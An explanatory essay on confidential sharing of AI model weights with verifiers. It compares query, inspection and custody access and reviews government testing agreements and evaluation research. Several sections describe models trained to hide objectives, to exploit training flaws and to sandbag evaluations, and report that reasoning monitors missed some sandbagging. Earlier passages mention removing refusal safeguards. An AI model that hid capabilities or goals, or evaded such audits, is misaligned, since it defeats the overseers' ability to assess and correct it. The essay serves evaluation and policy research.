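# Sharing AI model weights confidentially with trusted verifiers instead of publishing them

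## Model weights, who would receive them, and the argument for confidential sharing

A trained AI model consists of its weights, which are a very long list of numbers, and the code that uses them. A company that has trained a model can keep the weights to itself and sell access to the running system, or it can put them online for anyone to download, which is called public release or open-weight release. Confidential sharing is a middle option in which the company gives a chosen party access to the model, and that party checks the company's claims about it and keeps the details private. Verification researchers call the checking party the verifier and the developer or state that makes the claim the prover. Governments and developers already practise a limited form of confidential sharing, in which outside testers mostly work on the developer's own systems. Handing the weights over, placing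 them with a custodian and inspecting them jointly with another state are still proposals.

### What the weights are and what a copy allows

When a user types a question, software converts the text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of arithmetic, and converts the result into a prediction of the next fragment of text. The developer sets the weights through training, which means running the model on a vast number of examples and repeatedly adjusting the weights to bring its predictions closer to those examples. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that this takes a great deal of computing. Anyone who obtains the finished file of weights gets the result without paying for the training. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its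 AI Open* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the file would be about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive.

Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own or rented machines. *Background*, a chapter of a report on open weights by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), mentions health care and finance as industries that benefit, because they can use the model without sending their data to its developer. Running the model this way also prevents the developer from seeing how people use it.

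The holder can also change the model. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of new examples, can teach it a language that the original training covered poorly. Other methods shrink the file or merge several models into one. All of this takes far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch, and so does removing the model's safeguards.

Another reason researchers value a copy of the weights is that it lets them watch the model's intermediate calculations and interfere with them. The AI developer Thinking Machines gives two examples in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Researchers found that they could switch off a model's refusals of harmful requests by removing one direction in its internal activity, and that the training behind those refusals acts mainly on the first few fragments of an answer. The company says these discoveries were possible only because the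 researchers had open weights to study. However, Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* points out that someone who downloads a model still cannot see what its developer trained it on or why it behaves as it does. A verifier who receives only the weights would lack the same information.

A developer cannot take back model weights that someone has downloaded. The file works without any contact with the developer, and although a hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete its page, people who already have the file can pass it on. The French company Mistral AI published its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, observe that a developer who fixes a flaw also cannot make anyone install the fix, and that a malicious user has good reason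 to keep the flawed version.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* offers a partial answer to this. It argues that a government ban could apply to hosting platforms and cloud companies, putting a dangerous model out of ordinary reach. NTIA likewise notes that the largest models tend to run in commercial data centres, where legal orders have more effect. That seems right for a model the size of Kimi K3, at least inside the jurisdiction that issues the ban. A ban can make copies harder to use there, but it provides no way to confirm that every copy has been deleted.

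A developer who has given a verifier a copy of the weights cannot take it back. A government institute can promise to delete the file when its tests are over, but the developer has to rely on that promise. It therefore matters a lot whether the verifier holds the weights or only examines them on machines that the developer controls.

### Who would receive access

Government testing bodies are the most obvious candidates to receive the weights. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute around the international summit it hosted in 2023, to evaluate advanced models for the risks specific to them, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. The researchers Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper report in *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate on Now* (The Wire China,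 2026) that CAISI has also tested open models from abroad, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. For closed models, both bodies depend largely on voluntary agreements with developers. The executive order of June 2, 2026, which established a US framework for evaluating high-risk models before deployment, kept participation voluntary.

Private evaluators do similar work at a developer's invitation. Thinking Machines gave four of them early access to its Inkling model before releasing it. Apollo Research tested the model for scheming and sabotage, FAR.AI for assistance with weapons and cyberattacks, Scale AI for general misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users.

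An escrow agent would have the narrower job of holding the weights, or the keys that decrypt them, and releasing or using them only on conditions agreed beforehand. Software buyers already use a similar arrangement, in which a supplier deposits its source code with a neutral firm and the buyer receives the code if the supplier goes out of business. An escrow agent for weights needs to be good at safekeeping but may know nothing about testing AI, so it would probably have to work with an evaluator.

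The last candidate is an international agency that does not exist yet. Several writers propose modelling it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, wants a multilateral body that resembles the IAEA in function without copying it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also cites the START treaties as a precedent. Under those treaties, the United States and Russia monitored each other's nuclear arsenals with equipment designed to do so without revealing other secrets.

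### Where the idea comes from

Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, distinguished between openness about source code, capabilities, data, safety techniques and goals. A developer can therefore, in principle, be candid about what a system does without releasing the system itself. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argued that building trust takes some openness but rarely full openness, and that a laboratory can provide that openness by receiving visitors or by opening an individual system to detailed scrutiny.

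The term "structured access" comes from Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022). Under this approach, a developer keeps the system and lets other people interact with it, but limits what they may do and must stop them from modifying the system to get around those limits. Shevlane wanted to keep dangerous capabilities from becoming widely accessible while people continued to use the safe ones. His proposal was therefore mainly about use, and it left the developer in control of access.

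A year later, Seger and colleagues applied restricted access to a different purpose, checking the developer. They accepted that publication helps outsiders find faults, especially those that appear only when someone fine-tunes the model, but proposed privileged access for trusted, independently selected auditors as a less drastic way to find them. They cited as an early example the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation that tested OpenAI's GPT-4 for dangerous capabilities before its release. They thought that for most stress tests an auditor needs only to send the model inputs and read its outputs. For work that requires fine-tuning, the developer could provide a research interface that allows it, or a "gated download", in which named recipients get the weights to run on their own hardware.

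Seger and colleagues warned that gated downloads leak. In 2023, Meta had offered the weights of its LLaMA-1 model to researchers who applied for them, and the file soon reached the public. Seger and colleagues also warned that developers who choose their own auditors can pick lenient ones, so they wanted governments to consider compulsory audits.

In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) already cited structured access as an academic proposal that had shaped policy debate. They also criticized research on access for focusing on the general public and neglecting governments, safety institutes and other third parties, the recipients that confidential sharing needs.

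Another argument, based on relations between states, favours publication. Loke and Casper argue that because anyone can download an open-weight model, researchers in any country can inspect it and check it against a standard. Rival states can then check each other's models without blind trust or special infrastructure. For example, CAISI, an American agency, tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without needing Beijing's consent.

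The claim holds only for what a state's companies choose to publish. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that checks on public AI products, made through websites and programming interfaces, do not reveal large deployments that a state hides, such as a disinformation operation. Checks on downloaded models have the same limit. Publishing weights also gives a rival the model it is checking, and NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* warns that other countries could use American models to strengthen their military and intelligence services. Perhaps this is why *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) includes hotlines, incident sharing, joint testing exercises and shared evaluations among the ways states might reassure one another about AI, but not the release of weights.

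### The argument in steps

Confidential sharing is supposed to allow the same scrutiny as publication without the same loss of control. More exactly, it is supposed to provide assurance without proliferation. Assurance is justified confidence that a stated claim about a model is true. Proliferation is the spread of a usable copy of the model, or of an equal capability, to parties not meant to have it.

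1. A verifier with confidential access can learn what matters about a model.
2. Such access does not spread the model.
3. Those who need assurance have reason to believe the verifier.
4. Therefore confidential sharing gives assurance comparable to that of publication, at a lower risk of proliferation.

Each premise is open to serious doubt. On the first, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) told the US government that no existing method can rule out dangerous capabilities in a trained model, and that a model may behave differently if it can recognise a test. On the second, each additional place that stores the weights, and each additional person with access to them, increases the risk of theft or an accidental leak. On the third, a verifier bound to secrecy cannot show its evidence, so others have to trust its conclusions, even though the developer may have chosen the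 verifier or the developer's own government may run it.

The phrase "at a lower risk" in the conclusion assumes that withholding a model keeps its capability from dangerous people. Commey (2026) questions this in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, arguing that withholding delays only those who have no other way to get a comparable capability.

The first two premises are also in tension. A verifier who can only query a model poses little risk to its security but may miss a great deal. One who holds the weights can study them freely, but is also another party who might lose them. An arrangement that strengthens one premise will often weaken the other, so a defender of the argument has to find an arrangement that satisfies both.

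### Assurance for whom

"Those who need assurance" in premise 3 include different audiences, and the same arrangement can satisfy one while giving another no additional assurance.

A regulator is the easiest to satisfy. It may be the verifier itself, or may instruct the verifier and read the full findings, so it hardly has to take anyone's word. Its difficulty is almost entirely with premise 1, whether its staff had deep enough access, and enough skill and time, to find what was there. Publication would add the work of outside researchers, which a small agency might badly want, but a confidential arrangement could give the agency itself the same access. The regulator's position is different if it relies on a private evaluator picked by the developer.

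Members of the public cannot test a large model themselves, whether its weights are published or shared confidentially. Publication helps them indirectly, because academics, journalists and competitors can all examine the same weights and publicly dispute one another's findings. According to a letter supporting open-weight models that Microsoft (2026) published in August, closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". NTIA's *Policy Approaches* lists reduced transparency among the drawbacks of restricting publication. Under confidential sharing, the public would get a verdict, perhaps with a summary, from one or two institutions.

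That is less than publication offers, but for many models publication is not a realistic option. The most capable systems have generally been closed, and Özcan and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot verify whether a developer follows its own safety framework. For a model that nobody intends to publish, a trustworthy verdict would be better than the company's unsupported statement.

A rival state is the hardest audience to convince, because it has no reason to believe an institute that answers to the other side's government and will suspect that the model being inspected is not the one that matters. It could take part in the inspection, but the host would then have to worry about what information the rival's inspectors would take away. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that many arms treaties fail because access full enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets on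 which a state's security depends. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies their analysis to AI and concludes that AI arms control in general is unlikely to succeed, though it leaves more hope for an agreement limited to superintelligence.

Publishing the weights avoids the need for inspectors, but it gives up secrecy and would defeat the purpose of some agreements. For example, two states might want to monitor every use of a particular model. The most promising method that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies is to keep the weights in a small number of secure, monitored locations, which is impossible once anyone can download them.

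## Query access, inspection and custody: three kinds of confidential sharing

When a developer lets a verifier check a closed model, they must agree on where the weights will be during the check and what the verifier may do with them. With query access, the verifier sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs without seeing the weights. With inspection access, the verifier examines or modifies the model's internals on systems the developer controls, without taking a copy. With custody, the verifier holds a copy of the weights on its own systems.

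Writers on AI testing more often use the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box access. These terms describe how much of a model's workings an evaluator can see, but not who holds the weights. An evaluator who reads every intermediate calculation at the developer's office has white-box access but not custody.

### What each kind lets a verifier do

The simplest test is sampling. A language model generates text partly at random, so an evaluator sends the same prompt many times and counts how often the model gives, say, a usable answer to a question about nerve agents. Sampling is slow at finding rare behaviour, because an answer with a one in 10,000 chance takes, on average, 10,000 attempts to appear.

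Output probabilities provide a shortcut. Before a model produces each token, which is a word or a fragment of one, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Software then converts the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is normally

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed in the light of the tokens before it. An evaluator who can read these numbers can therefore calculate that a specific answer has a chance of one in 10,000 without ever seeing the model give it. The method works only for answers that the evaluator has thought to write out, and the same dangerous advice can take countless wordings. Probabilities also give away some of the developer's secrets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026),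 in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that an outsider can use them to work out a model's size and details of its architecture.

Query access, in which the evaluator only sends prompts and reads answers, can extend to versions of the model without safeguards. Developers usually train a commercial model to refuse dangerous requests, and they add classifiers, which are separate programs that screen prompts and answers. When such a system does not explain how to grow a pathogen, the evaluator cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a safeguard blocked the answer. The developer can help by switching off the classifiers and supplying a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse.

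Inspection access goes beyond query access by letting a verifier fine-tune the model and study its internals on the developer's own servers. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. To study the internals, the verifier reads the activations, which are the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model processes a prompt, and can alter them midway to see how the answer changes. The verifier can also use gradients, which show how much a small change in an activation or a weight would change the output, to help search for inputs that defeat a safeguard.

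A verifier with custody can do these things without asking permission, and can also run the model without the developer watching. In the other two arrangements, the developer's machines process every test, so the developer can usually record the questions, and a promise not to look at them is hard to check. This is a serious problem for a government whose questions about weapons are secret. It also worries evaluators who think a developer might train its next model on their tests. However, a verifier with custody has to supply the computers and engineers and protect the weights from theft.

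| | Query access | Inspection access | Custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Output probabilities | If the interface reports them | If the developer permits it | Yes |
| A version without safeguards | If the developer supplies one | If the developer supplies one or lets the verifier train one | Yes, since the verifier can remove them |
| Fine-tuning | No | If the developer permits it | Yes |
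| Reading and changing activations | No | If the developer permits it | Yes |
| Running the model unobserved | Not normally | Not normally | Yes |

### Access to the model, to information and in time

Charnock and colleagues say an evaluator needs information about the model and enough time to study it, as well as access to it. They drew up a scale because the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without defining the term.

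One scale of model access starts with none before release, so evaluators can test only the product on sale, with its safeguards in place and a cap on the number of queries. Black-box access lets them query the model before release and may include helpful-only versions, copies saved at various points in training, the model's written reasoning and a switch for the classifiers. Grey-box access adds probabilities and logits, a view of some activations, control over the sampling method, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. White-box access also lets evaluators change the activations, use gradients, test the classifiers separately from the model and fine-tune with a custom loss function. A loss function is the formula that scores the model's errors during training, so an evaluator who can rewrite it controls the aim of the training as well as the examples.

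The information covers the training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the developer's own evaluations, and its safeguards. A developer can disclose a little or a lot about each. For its evaluations, the least it can offer is a yes-or-no assurance. OpenAI gave one to METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, attesting that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Full disclosure would mean handing over the reports and transcripts so that evaluators could check the method for mistakes themselves.

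The Code of Practice calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they cannot design new tests or repeat those that failed. During a longer evaluation, however, the developer may keep changing the model and release something different from what the evaluators tested.

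They combine these parts into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which they believe correspond to the standards the Code calls "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. AL2 includes log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the output probabilities.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, with helpful-only versions and control of the classifiers | Adds fine-tuning on custom data, log-probabilities, sampling controls and classifier responses | Adds full access to activations, gradients, logits and classifiers, and custom loss functions |
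| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, assertions about internal tests, design and performance of safeguards | Adds tool and sampling settings and detailed evaluation methods | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and the datasets used for safety training |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step-changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

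A developer cannot make up for a lack of one kind of access by giving more of another. An evaluator who can only query a model will struggle to find a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off), even with the entire training dataset. Thousands of pages of internal reports are not much use to someone who has four days to read them.

None of the three levels requires custody. A developer could grant everything in AL3 through an interface to its own servers or during visits to its offices. A verifier with custody could still fall short of AL3 if the weights came without the training data and internal reports. It therefore makes sense for a verifier to negotiate depth of access and possession of the weights separately.

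Charnock and colleagues think that companies could offer AL2 now. They found precedents for most of it, including log-probabilities and fine-tuning on custom data, but in January 2026 they reported that no external evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. They relied on public information, so they could have missed a private trial.

### The American and British testing agreements

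CAISI, the US government's testing body, announced its first agreements with developers in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. CAISI has since renegotiated both, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that a spokesperson confirmed they continue under updated memoranda. On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

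NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, gives the fullest official account of the programme in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. When it was published, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently gave CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments.

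None of this shows whether any developer handed over its weights. NIST writes that developers "provide CAISI with models", which could mean sending the files or opening a private connection to their own servers. It does not mention weights or say whose machines ran the models. The removal of safeguards does not show that weights were shared, because a developer can also offer a helpful-only version through query access.

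A classified setting also doesn't show which kind of access a government has, because the developer can keep control of a model used for classified work. OpenAI agreed in 2026 to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. According to the company's description of the terms in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't*, OpenAI deploys the models only through the cloud, keeps full discretion over the safeguards and has its own security-cleared staff involved. OpenAI also refused to supply the Pentagon with versions that lack safeguards, although CAISI often receives such versions for testing.

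Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models before release on similar terms. According to Charnock and colleagues, it and Apollo Research each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, far less than the 20 business days required even for AL1, the lowest level. The institute has had much better access to safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI have given it and CAISI several versions of their classifiers, along with classifier scores, details of the safeguards' architecture and lists of known vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues count this access as AL2.

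They do not report that either institute received weights. They also say that nobody had tried white-box access on a closed model, which makes such a transfer unlikely before 2026, because an institute that held the weights could have read the activations at any time. This is an inference from public reports, and it does not cover the agreements of May 2026. The public reports describe query access to both ordinary and unsafeguarded versions, with unusually full information about the classifiers. They do not show where the weights were held during the classified American tests.

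### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

In one case, a closed model's weights clearly did go to a government laboratory. On January 30, 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which works for the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), announced that it would install one of OpenAI's latest reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. Venado would then move to a classified network and serve researchers from Los Alamos and the two other main US nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

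In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), published the same day, OpenAI said it would carry out the deployment with Microsoft, review the nuclear security uses selectively and have researchers with security clearances advise on safety. The company was also courting a new administration. According to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*, it announced the deal at a Washington meeting attended by members of Congress and representatives of President Trump, and presented it as a way to support American leadership in AI.

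The weights of OpenAI's o3 model arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory in May. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* describes a company representative bringing them in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed guards. In the laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), dated May 8, an official explained that the plan had always been to move the Venado supercomputer to the secure network. Vox reports that the move happened in August, after scientists had used the system for a wide range of research. On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that Venado was running o3 on the classified network.

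Researchers type questions to the model from their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT. The laboratory says their work includes studying the ageing of plutonium and protection against biological threats. Venado also simulates how nuclear weapons would behave under stress. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that he was surprised at "how fast people became dependent on it". The move also cut off several unclassified projects that had been using the machine.

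Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory mentioned weights or briefcases in these announcements, but their statements imply that the weights were transferred. The laboratory reported that o3 runs on Venado's own chips, and OpenAI confirmed in *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) that it had deployed reasoning models on the machine. According to Vox, the laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet. A model can therefore run there only if its weights are there too. Neither party stated whether the laboratory may fine-tune the model, who can read the weights, or what must happen to them when the partnership ends.

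This is custody, and it is a counterexample to the claim that no leading developer would let another organization hold its weights. A weapons laboratory already has guards, isolated networks and staff with security clearances, so it could protect a model in ways that a small testing institute would find hard to match. The laboratory holds the weights, but the scientists who use the model need only query access. A verifier could likewise let a few administrators handle the weights while its evaluators work through an interface.

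However, the laboratory wanted o3 as a research tool, and nobody asked it to check OpenAI's claims about the model. Los Alamos has also worked with OpenAI on evaluations, including one on how scientists can safely use AI in biology laboratories, but OpenAI describes that work separately from the Venado deployment. OpenAI had much to gain from a prestigious customer. It would have less reason to send the weights of an unreleased model to an agency that might recommend against its release. Venado is therefore better evidence that custody is feasible than that developers would accept it for verification.

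### Cases on the border

Fine-tuning through an interface is a shallow form of inspection. Customers can already do it with some commercial models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains an altered version of the model on its own machines, and the customer queries the result. This resembles query access because the customer never sees the weights, but the customer has changed the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues call fine-tuning grey-box when the evaluator supplies only the data and white-box when the evaluator also supplies the loss function. Their grey-box category specifies unfiltered fine-tuning. This matters because an evaluator who wants to know whether further training would bring out knowledge of weapons has to train on examples that a commercial service would probably reject.

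A verifier's machine inside the developer's building is harder to classify. Suppose a government agency brings its own server to a developer's data centre, loads the weights onto it, and agrees that the server will never leave. The category depends on who controls the machine. If the agency alone has the administrator's password and could copy the file onto a drive, it has custody, and the guards at the door are a precaution against theft. If the developer has to approve everything that comes off the server, including test results, the agency has inspection access, even though it owns the hardware. Likewise, a ministry does not have custody of weights on a developer's locked server in its basement.

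The developer also needs to restrict what the inspector takes off the machine to keep inspection distinct from custody. Charnock and colleagues cite research suggesting that someone with access to activations and gradients might reconstruct parts of a model, or even its weights. An inspector who could export such data without limit might eventually have something close to a copy.

Someone who holds an encrypted copy of the weights without the key has the entire file but cannot run, fine-tune or examine the model, and learns nothing about how it behaves. This is only storage until they receive the key, which gives them custody of a usable model. The deposit still carries a risk, because the secrecy of the weights depends on the key for as long as any encrypted copy survives. Escrow proposals aim to reduce this risk by splitting the key among several parties, or by decrypting the weights only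 inside a secure enclave, which is hardware designed to hide data from the machine's operator.

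## Assurance: what evaluators can establish with the weights that they cannot without them

A verifier may want to establish that a model has a dangerous capability, that it lacks one, or that it will behave well once deployed. Evaluators often report on all three as "safety", but each needs different evidence. One demonstration proves that a capability is present, while proving its absence would mean ruling out every prompt, tool and round of further training that might bring it out. A claim of good behaviour is a prediction about situations nobody has tested. Experiments since 2024 suggest that access to a model's internals helps a good deal with finding capabilities, less with ruling them out, and only unreliably with predicting behaviour.

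### The case against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues for giving auditors deeper access to models. When it was written, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading closed models could do little more than send prompts and read answers. The paper gives several reasons why such audits miss too much, and later work has supported some of them better than others.

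The most basic is that nobody can try every input. Evaluators have to guess which prompts matter, and no finite number of queries guarantees anything without further assumptions. Some arithmetic shows how little a clean record proves. If an evaluator draws n prompts at random and the model fails on none of them, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that solves

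(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is roughly 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, the model might still fail in 300 conversations out of a million. Even this bound holds only if the test prompts resemble what users will type, and attackers deliberately type unusual things.

An evaluator with the weights can use gradients to search for failures instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues noted that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on open models and then trying them on the closed ones. This is good evidence that white-box methods are powerful, but it also means that an evaluator who can only query a model can get some of the same benefit by developing attacks on an open one.

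Another objection was that query access hides a system's parts, so an auditor cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. This objection is weaker now that government testers receive separate classifier scores and models with reduced safeguards.

Black-box results can also mislead, because a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated a cruder kind of cheating, in which the developer answers a query with the model's response to some other input. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and built detectors to spot the false responses. They measured each detector by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen false response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing,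 and 1 is perfect. Detectors that saw only the predicted class stayed at about 0.5 however many queries they had. On average, access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 to the AUROC, access to the layer nearest the output added 0.06, and access to the layer nearest the input added 0.05.

Deeper access made much less difference when Goyal and colleagues measured fairness, meaning the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. It cut the error in the estimate by only 0.01 to 0.03, while extra queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller detectors. These classifiers took only five input features, so the figures are weak evidence about large language models. The reason for the contrast probably still applies to them, because estimating average outputs requires many outputs and little else. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that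 every audit needs black-box testing because it provides direct evidence of how the system behaves in practice.

Casper and colleagues had the highest hopes for interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. In their example, an auditor worries that a model panders to its users' politics. The auditor can compare its answers to conservative and liberal users, but can never compare enough answers to rule out pandering. The auditor would have stronger evidence if no classifier could identify a user's politics from the model's activations, because the model cannot act on information that its activations do not encode. In practice, an auditor tries only a few classifiers, and a better one might succeed where those fail. Casper and colleagues also called these methods imperfect and said that nobody yet knew how to scale a thorough analysis to large models.

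### Searching for a planted goal

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested the value of access more directly. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training was scored and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know the goal then tried to find it, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and the training data found the goal, while the team that could only query the model did not.

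Only one team worked without the weights, so its failure may partly reflect its skill or luck. Some of the advantage attributed to the weights may also have come from the training data.

To repeat the exercise many times, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

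With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools did not need access to the model's internals. They used a helper model to write many varied prompts that made the target continue raw text (58.0% success), write the user's side of a conversation (53.2%), or finish an answer someone else had begun (51.6%). Tools that read or altered activations helped most on the easiest group of models, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the tougher training against confession, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

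One of the behaviours was scepticism about AI regulation. In one version of the model with this behaviour, the agent found it in one of 16 runs by chatting. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into recognisable topics, raised this to eight runs, and two of the query-only tools raised it to 15.

These results suggest that internal access does not always help an auditor do better, though the internals may still have contained useful information. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often ignored good evidence or followed false leads. For example, when they altered a model's activations to make it more honest, the model often admitted to faults it did not have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. A skilled human team might make better use of the same tools. But the researchers had planted these behaviours through narrow training, which may leave clearer traces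 inside a model than a fault that emerges by itself.

Having a lot of internal data could also make an auditor's report more impressive without making it more accurate. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) found that giving auditors evidence from inside a small model changed what their reports cited, but a citation does not show that the evidence was valid.

AuditBench's best tools worked through inputs and outputs, but they needed control over the raw text that enters the model, which ordinary chat products do not normally give. A verifier negotiating access might gain more from that control than from seeing the activations.

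### Capabilities that a model hides

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, is a harder problem for evaluators with only query access because the failure they see is believable. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied whether further training could recover an ability that prompting had failed to reveal. They trained models, most with about seven billion parameters, to answer like a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to restore the strong answers without the password.

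Fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem also recovered hidden performance on other kinds. When the researchers had only weak examples but could recognise a good answer, they could usually recover the ability with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's better attempts.

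Results were worse when the examples were often wrong, and adding more of them did not help. This matters more for the most dangerous capabilities than for school maths, because nobody can supply a correct worked example of something that no human expert knows how to do.

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice et al., 2024) describes a method that needs no examples. Adding small random changes, or noise, to a model's weights should make it slightly worse, but it often improved the scores of sandbagging models. In 61% to 100% of trials, depending on the model, the improvement was larger than any seen in the same model under normal conditions. The most effective amount of noise varied by model and test, so an evaluator would have to search for it.

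Both methods change the weights, so an evaluator limited to queries cannot use them. Reading the model's written reasoning is a poor substitute. Li and colleagues found that leading models could sandbag undetected 16% to 36% of the time when monitors read their reasoning, according to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026).

Britain's AI Security Institute tested how well such methods work when the evaluators do not know the answer. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and a blue team had to judge whether each one was. The blue team had the weights throughout. It spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes, which are simple classifiers used to look for patterns associated with, for example, deception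 in a model's activations. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also train the models.

The table gives the blue team's confidence that each model was sandbagging. To win, the team had to give every sandbagger at least 90% and every harmless model no more than 50%.

| Model | What it was | Before training was allowed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Harmless, with an odd writing style | 92% | 92% |
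| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The team was right about one model out of five at first, and about two in the end. After the first round, it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the sandbaggers. Probes had shown signs of deception in Cedar on many tests, but the team did not trust them enough to rely on them. It had some reason for this, since the probes also reacted to Baobab's harmless habit of using double negatives and gave no useful signal on Oak.

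Fine-tuning on one correct example raised Cedar's scores so sharply that the blue team identified it. Taylor and colleagues later found that the same method would have raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 percentage points, but the blue team had run out of time to try it. But training also improved some harmless models. Baobab, for example, gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, and the team continued to suspect it.

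An evaluator who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be does not need to determine whether it was hiding an ability. If further training brings out the ability to design a weapon, that ability matters either way. The game therefore supports fine-tuning as a way to show what a model can do, but not as a reliable way to tell whether it was hiding something.

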